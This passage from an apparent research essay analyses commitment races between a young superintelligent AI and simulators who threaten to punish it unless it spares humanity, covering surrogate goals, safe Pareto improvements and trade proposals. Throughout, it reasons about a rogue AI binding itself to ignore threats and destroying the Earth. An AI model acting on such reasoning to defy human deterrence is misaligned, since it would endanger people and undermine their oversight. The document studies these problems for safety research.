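Yudkowsky denied that superintelligences would play this game, in which each player chooses a level of sophistication and the highest level wins $9. He expects sufficiently smart agents to bargain in a way that gives nobody a reason to try to outdo them. If you met someone stupid enough to play this game, you would refuse every offer below $9, whatever level they chose.

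Soto agreed that a superintelligence could do this, and that most of them conceivably would, but he didn't see why it was likely. Never rewarding attempts to outdo you is already an idea of fairness, and other minds may not share it. He asked Yudkowsky to consider a nascent superintelligence that has good reason to be stubborn, because it believes that most other agents are simulating it and will adapt to whatever they find. In *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, Soto clarifies that he and Yudkowsky disagree about updateless agents with the sort of prior that superintelligences built in the real world might have, not about every mind that could exist.

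Soto's argument seems stronger than Yudkowsky's in the case of simulators. The AI in the May 2010 objection is exactly the stubborn opponent Soto describes. Yudkowsky advises refusing such opponents and letting them take the loss, but Soto points out that you then lose too. Simulators who follow this advice with an AI that has bound itself end up in a standoff.

### Kokotajlo's moderate optimism

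Kokotajlo considers commitment races one of his top priorities, but he expects AIs to manage them better than people do. He no longer looks only for a simple formula. A wise person with good tools might handle these situations better than any standard decision theory, and an AI could reason like such a person.

He also thinks agents tend to move away from consequentialism once they understand where it leads. Real agents, human or artificial, don't start out as pure consequentialists unless somebody builds them that way. They inherit defences against exploitation from evolution, culture or training. If most of the agents you meet have such defences, reckless demands will get you into many fights and may make others unite against you. The incentive to commit to such demands is strong only if you expect to meet mostly consequentialists.

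His example from ordinary life is kidnapping. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. He expects that AIs as competent as people at handling threats will squabble, fight occasionally and eventually set up a stable society with norms.

This is reassuring about AIs that share a world, but less so about a young AI and its simulators. No government has authority over both, and they can't build a reputation with each other. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo himself gives reasons not to rely too much on the human record. An AI can make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, whereas people rarely manage to bind themselves for life. An AI may also be harder to retaliate against. And people do make brutal threats and fight destructive wars, especially when no authority governs them.

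Dai thought exploitation could be much worse among superintelligences than among people. Human exploiters need their victims' labour and fear a revolt, so they have to keep them alive and reasonably content. A superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI that shares the superintelligence's goals and let that AI take over. Matolcsi's simulators ask something similar of AIs that want only to survive.

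Kokotajlo distinguishes being exploited from being badly treated. Nobody can exploit an agent that never gives in to threats, because nobody profits from threatening it. But another agent that is already committed to hurting it may do so anyway, and if there are enough such agents, refusing may leave it worse off than giving in.

DiGiovanni doesn't expect extreme demands to be the norm either, because more agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. But an agent with unusual values or beliefs may still think an extreme demand is worth the risk. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), he therefore turns to ways to make conflict less harmful without requiring anyone to agree on what is fair.

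## Commitments that leave a way out

Several people have proposed commitments that are less rigid than the two that cause a standoff, because they also specify what happens if the other side has committed too. Most of these people had in mind AIs that share a world and can exchange messages, which a young AI and its simulators can't do. So for each proposal, it matters whether the parties have to communicate, whether both must adopt it beforehand, and whether each could expect the other to have adopted it.

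A way out of a commitment has to be one that the other side can't exploit. Simply withdrawing a demand on finding that the other side has made an incompatible one may not work, as DiGiovanni explains in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. He imagines two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done. If one of them were known to back down when the demands conflict, the other would do better to demand a lot, so both might prefer demands they can't withdraw.

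### Agreeing on the facts first

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested that an agent commit to a procedure instead of a demand. When the agent meets a bargaining partner, the two use everything they know by then to agree on a model of their situation, and apply a fairness rule such as the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to it. The agent can commit to this early and keep learning, because whatever it learns goes into the model.

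The model can matter more than the rule. Suppose again that people would give up 1,000 planets to save the Earth and that sparing it costs the AI one planet. Let q be the chance that people solve alignment, and P the number of planets they pay if they do. The AI then gains qP − (1 − q) on average, and people gain 1,000(1 − q) − qP. Both fairness rules make these gains equal, which gives

P = 500.5 × (1 − q)/q.

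The fair number of planets is about 500 if q is 50%, 4,500 if q is 10%, and 56 if q is 90%. An AI and its simulators could both apply this rule honestly and still disagree by thousands of planets if they estimate q differently.

*Collaborative game specification* (Clifton 2021) describes how two agents might agree on a model when each has a reason to lie about its own. In its example, two AIs play Chicken, and each sees the payoffs with a small random error. By default, each calculates which of them should swerve to give the highest total payoff, and acts on that. Their errors differ, so they crash a quarter of the time. Under Clifton's procedure, they report the payoffs they saw, average the two reports and play the resulting game. Each could gain by distorting its report, so each refuses to average reports that are too far apart and returns to its default. This discourages lying, but it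 also means the AIs sometimes fail to agree. Clifton adds that developers would still have to coordinate on training their AIs to do this, and that agents could agree on a model in which fighting is rational.

Simulators can do half of this without any messages. They can read the AI's estimate of q in a copy's mind, so the AI can't misstate it. But the AI has to guess their estimate, and then guess what model both sides would have agreed on. It also gains nothing from the procedure unless they have adopted it too. It might expect them to have thought of dividing the gains by some rule, but it has much less reason to expect them to have chosen the same rule and the same way of combining estimates.

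Kokotajlo thought the commitment might be reasonable but was wary because other commitments that had seemed good to him turned out to be dangerous. He also wondered about agents who are otherwise cooperative but don't want to agree on a model. The commenter suggested an exception for anyone whose reasons persuade a trusted "deliberation module", a part of the agent that weighs arguments. Kokotajlo liked this as long as the module reasons about general principles, not expected results.

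### A delay before commitments bind

A protocol called Boomerang is meant for agents who commit in haste without seeing what the other has done. It relies on a shared system for registering commitments, such as the Ethereum network or a powerful international body, and has three basic rules:

1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay.
2. During the delay, whoever made it decides whether to keep it, and sends the system this decision in a scrambled form that nobody can read yet and the sender can't change. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so it doesn't pay to leak it.
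3. Only the agent whose delay ends later may make its decision depend on the other's.

Suppose Alice and Bob are playing a version of Chicken in which each loses 100 if they crash, a player who swerves loses 20, and a player who goes straight while the other swerves gains 10. The delay is one minute. Alice commits to going straight one second after the start, and Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen her commitment. They would crash without the protocol, but it lets Bob submit the decision "if Alice keeps her commitment, I withdraw mine". Alice can't submit the equivalent, because her delay ends first. She keeps her commitment and Bob swerves.

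A fourth rule lets Alice and Bob improve on this hasty result. During the delay, Bob can offer a deal in which they both stop, and he then declares Alice the braver driver and pays her 1. She would get 11 instead of 10, and he would lose 1 instead of 20. He may let her decision depend on this offer, even though the offer becomes final after her commitment does.

Nothing forces Bob to back down, and he may go straight anyway, hoping to frighten Alice. Agents might also bind themselves outside the system, and preventing this is probably the hardest part of the proposal. The hope is that each agent would use the same system because the others do.

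A young AI and its simulators have no shared system, and Boomerang doesn't help an agent that uses it alone. Even if both had resolved to follow its rules, they might disagree about who came second. The simulators could say that Nelson made his promise in 2007, decades before the AI existed, while the AI could say that its modification came first because the simulators see it before they decide whether to punish. If each thinks it was first, both keep their commitments and the standoff results. If each thinks it was second, both back down, which suits the simulators well because the AI spares humanity and they have nobody to punish.

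### Penalties that grow with the overlap

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* gives a rule for limiting damage when both sides have already committed to slightly incompatible demands. Two sides dividing a pie each commit to a share before seeing the other's commitment. A side that has demanded D per cent destroys anything the other takes beyond 100 − D. It then destroys another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of D.

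Suppose both demand 51%. They take 50% each, and each destroys one point of the other's share, which leaves 49%. Each is now two points short of 51, so each destroys one more point, which leaves 48%. The shortfall has grown by a point, so each destroys another half a point, which leaves 47.5%. The shares keep shrinking by smaller and smaller amounts, next to 47.25%, and approach 47%.

To find the end point for any common demand D, let x be the share each side finally keeps. It equals the 100 − D that the other side allows, minus half of the other side's shortfall:

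x = (100 − D) − (D − x)/2.

Multiplying the equation by 2 gives 2x = 200 − 3D + x, so x = 200 − 3D. If both sides demand 51% (D = 51), each keeps 47%. If both demand 60%, each keeps only 20%, and they destroy three-fifths of the pie. Nothing is left once both demand two-thirds.

If the demands differ, then by the same reasoning each side keeps its own demand minus twice the overlap, as long as this leaves both with something. So if the demands already overlap, raising yours by a point lowers what you keep by one point and what the other side keeps by two.

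The second penalty is necessary, though it may look vindictive. Suppose one side demands 51% and the other 70%. With only the first penalty, the greedy side would get 49% and the other 30%. But 49% is the most the greedy side could have got from this opponent anyway, so it would have lost nothing by demanding 70% in the hope of meeting someone who asked for only 30%. With both penalties, the greedy side gets 28%, but the other side's share also falls, from 30% to 9%.

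The author restated the rule in a comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 post about AIs that can make credible commitments, but said they no longer believed the rest of the original post. The rule doesn't depend on those other claims. If two sides follow it and make a small mistake about each other, they lose a little, whereas two rigid sides would lose everything.

The parties don't need to communicate before they commit, and they aren't supposed to look at each other's demands first. Afterwards, each must be able to see what the other demanded and destroy part of what the other gets. Simulators can do both with a copy of the AI. The original AI can't see the simulators' demand, and it can reduce what they get only by sparing fewer people. It also needs the simulators to follow the same rule, because simulators who are bound to switch off any AI that takes too much won't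 just reduce its share.

If both sides did follow the rule, it would soften the standoff without ending it. Suppose the AI demands everything and the simulators think it should give up a tenth. The AI leaves them nothing, so nobody in the failed world survives. The simulators cut the copy to 90% and then take another 5 points for their own shortfall, leaving it with 85%. An AI that was sure of being the copy and could still change its demand would rather yield and keep 90%, but one that had committed to demanding everything would lose 15% instead of everything.

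### Threats against something worthless

All of these proposals require the two sides to agree on something, such as a fairness rule, a register or a scale of penalties. Safe Pareto improvements require less agreement. They are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off as before, whatever strategies the agents would otherwise have used. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that the center held a workshop in February 2026 on how AI companies could make such changes more likely, and published DiGiovanni's agenda in April.

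One example is a surrogate goal, which *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) traces to a 2017 proposal by Baumann. The agent starts to care about something of no real value, so that anyone who wants to threaten the agent can threaten that thing instead.

Suppose a young AI makes itself care whether anyone deletes a certain list of random numbers. It is now as likely to give in to a threat to delete the list as to an equally credible threat to switch the AI itself off. Simulators who inspect a copy of the AI discover this and threaten the list, because deleting it takes fewer resources than the punishment they had planned.

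In the small game from earlier, the AI gets 9 and the simulators get 10 if the AI yields. If it ignores them and they punish it, the AI gets 0 and the simulators get −1. Suppose an AI of this kind yields 60% of the time, and the simulators always punish it when it doesn't.

- Without the surrogate goal, the AI averages 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, and the simulators average 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6.
- With it, an AI that ignores them loses only its list. By its original goal, it still gets the full 10, so it averages 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 10 = 9.4. If deleting the list costs the simulators 0.1, they average 5.96.

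Both sides are better off, and neither has had to change its demands or accept the other's idea of fairness. The simulators would gain much more if the original threat were something they found repugnant, such as torture. But the surrogate goal protects only the copy and the simulators, not the people the simulators were trying to save. The AI still ignores the simulators 40% of the time, and everyone in those failed worlds dies.

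Of the proposals so far, this one suits the AI's situation best. The AI doesn't need to send any messages, because the simulators find the surrogate goal when they inspect the copy. It can adopt the goal on its own, and needs only some hope that they would choose the threat that is easier to carry out. If they ignore the list and switch the copy off, the AI has lost little, provided it responds to threats against its original goal as it did before. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* recommends this version of surrogate goals for that reason.

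The simulators can substitute a different punishment only if their commitment allows it. If they have bound themselves to switch off every AI that harms humans, they can't delete a list instead, even if they would prefer to. To keep that option, they would have had to commit to some punishment that the AI minds as much as being switched off, without specifying which.

### When the improvement is not safe

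Many safe Pareto improvements require the parties to act together. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. If both players dare, they crash and each gets −9. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5, and if both swerve, each gets 3. Instead of driving, the players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper, and they bind themselves in advance to actions and payments for every combination. The agreement turns each payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5, so each player now gets −2 if both dare, while a lone swerver gets 3 and the other player still gets 5. The new game has the same structure as the old one, so both players should play it the same way, and neither can do worse. But they need a joint, binding agreement before they start, which a young AI and its simulators can't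 make.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents who choose separately, each submitting a program that can read the other's code. In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, one program demands half of a successor AI's values, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Each program adds a clause that applies if the other has a similar clause and their demands clash. The program then proposes that they fight without doomsday devices, and fights that way if the two proposals match. In all other cases, it acts as it would have without the clause.

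DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, given certain beliefs about the other side, each player does at least as well by being willing to fall back to the outcome where each gets the lowest payoff it could receive under any efficient agreement. An agreement is efficient if it can't be improved for one player without hurting the other.

In the small game, the efficient outcomes run from (9, 10), where the AI yields, to (10, 0), where the simulators relent. Across these outcomes, the AI gets at least 9 and the simulators get at least 0, so the fallback is (9, 0). This is far better for the AI than the standoff's (0, −1) and slightly better for the simulators, but the simulators get 0 because the AI has killed the people they care about. The two sides may do better than the fallback, but DiGiovanni and colleagues show that there are always beliefs under which they won't, even with repeated renegotiation.

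The fallback also creates a danger, because an AI that expects at least 9 after ignoring the simulators has no reason to yield to them. DiGiovanni proposes that each party take part in the fallback only if this doesn't cause the other to demand more. A stricter version requires the other party's demands to be the same as if it had known that nobody would soften the conflict. Simulators could test this by running a copy of the AI that believes there is no fallback. They would then offer the fallback only if the copy still ignored them. The AI can't run the same test on the simulators.

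Other conditions can fail too:

- The parties may insist on different improvements and end up with none.
- The proof assumes that nobody treats a program more harshly for offering to renegotiate. DiGiovanni admits that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking, because it makes its offer unconditionally and so invites exploitation.
- The proof also assumes that the two sides choose independently and can verify exactly what the other's program would have done in other circumstances. The simulators can verify this about the AI, but the AI can only estimate it about them.
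- An agent may rule out the improvement before it has heard of it. DiGiovanni describes developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, the AI could no longer get permission to adopt a surrogate goal.

The order of commitments also matters for surrogate goals. If an AI decides how stubborn to be before it cares about its list, it has nothing to lose from threats against the list when it decides, and other parties may refuse to go along. It should adopt the surrogate goal first. This gives a young AI another reason to hurry, although hurrying to adopt a surrogate goal is much less dangerous than hurrying to bind itself to a demand. DiGiovanni suggests that companies could help by including good explanations of safe Pareto improvements in their training data.

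### Leaving the choice to a wiser self

An agent can also restrict what it will do later without settling everything. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* divides bargaining into the time before and the time after each agent knows the other's complete strategy. In the first period, an agent might hand its remaining decisions to a successor with a surrogate goal, or to one that its makers have trained to bargain impartially. It can also avoid learning what the other side has committed to until the successor is ready, so that nobody gains by committing to high demands in the meantime. But the other side may do the same, and then neither can influence what the other commits to.

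One commenter on Kokotajlo's post, who works on safe Pareto improvements, thought people should mostly leave bargaining strategy to smarter AIs and focus on putting such safeguards in place before it is too late. Kokotajlo agreed and added that AIs could put off the choice as well.

A young AI can leave itself a way out alone and without telling anybody. To do so, it has to leave people alive, because a wiser version of itself couldn't easily undo their deaths. While it waits, it gives up the use of one planet and perhaps expands later than it otherwise would. People in the failed world would then survive for a while even though neither side had won the race.

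Matolcsi's simulators would treat this kind of waiting as a refusal, because the wiser AI will probably find out whether its world is real before it commits to sparing anyone. The young AI could satisfy them by making that one commitment and leaving every other decision to its later self, including how to respond to other threats and what to ask for in later deals.

Simulators can put off their choice more easily, as Nelson did with his second-order promise. If the AI also leaves its decision to a later self, two mature minds work out each other's policies, with less need to hurry. Each side benefits from the other's patience, but neither can confirm it, and an AI that waits may find that the simulators committed long ago.

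### From punishment to trade

The simulators could instead give up the threat. In the 2010 discussion, a commenter recalled that a contributor called norman noman and others had reworked Nelson's scheme on the SL4 mailing list in 2007. The commenter thought that Nelson's own version fell a few steps short of making sense, but that the reworked one did make sense. It replaced one-way deterrence with cooperation between the rogue AI and the aligned AI, and presumably among many more of both kinds, all simulating each other. The commenter said this version has no first-mover advantage, but was undecided about whether the world really works this way.

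In another participant's description of such a trade, the rogue AI would spare people in its own world, even though this would set back its calculation somewhat, if the winners in other histories ran the calculation for it. This works even if the AI never wonders whether it is in a simulation, as long as the trade is credible and the AI cares about what happens in other histories.

The figures from the 2010 inequality show what the AI could gain from a trade. Nelson's AI has a 99% chance of finishing C if it destroys the Earth and a 95% chance if it spares the Earth. Suppose that people solve alignment in half of all histories. Without a trade, the AI destroys the Earth wherever it arises, and C is finished in 0.5 × 99%, or about half, of all histories. With a trade, the AI spares the Earth and people finish C wherever they win, so the total is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 100%, or 97.5%. An AI that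 had bound itself to ignore threats could still accept the trade, since nobody is threatening it, and simulators would not need to commit to punishing it.

The same participant worried about the resources this would take, because people might have built an enormous number of rogue AIs. It would be ironic if people reached a good future and then used all their resources to simulate the disasters they had avoided. Trading with a random sample would take fewer resources, just as it does for punishment. The participant also thought that few AIs would have a goal that suited such a trade. Matolcsi's version, in which people give the AI planets, extends the trade to AIs that want as much as possible of something, since people can hand over planets whatever the AI wants to do with them.

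The AI and the simulators don't exchange messages, so each has to predict whether the other will take part in this trade. If only the AI does, it gives up the Earth for nothing, and if only the simulators do, they give something up for people who are already dead. The AI also has to worry that people will break their word once they are safe. But it has more reason to expect a trade than a punishment, because both sides can see beforehand that they would gain from trading.

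The two sides can still race over the price. With an even chance of success and the values used earlier, both gain from any payment between 1 and 1,000 planets. Suppose the AI might bind itself to accept no less than 900, and the simulators might bind themselves to pay no more than 10. Each row gives the average gain in planets:

| | AI's gain | People's gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the AI binds itself, and they pay 900** | 449.5 | 50 |
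| **Only the simulators bind themselves, and they pay 10** | 4.5 | 495 |
| **Both bind themselves, and there is no trade** | 0 | 0 |

This is another game of Chicken, but the outcome is less bad if neither side yields. Nobody punishes a copy, and the AI is no worse off than if the simulators had never existed, but the people in the failed world still die. Remedies for clashing demands, such as random refusal, also work better here than against a threat, because the two sides have a gain to divide.

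How hard they race depends on how much they care about how many planets the AI gets. If each additional planet is worth less to the AI than the last, 10 planets and 900 are almost the same to it on top of a universe, so it has little reason to hold out, whereas an AI that values every planet equally does have a reason. People who would give up 1,000 planets can make a clash less likely by offering much more than 10, but an AI that foresees this has more reason to hold out for a larger offer.
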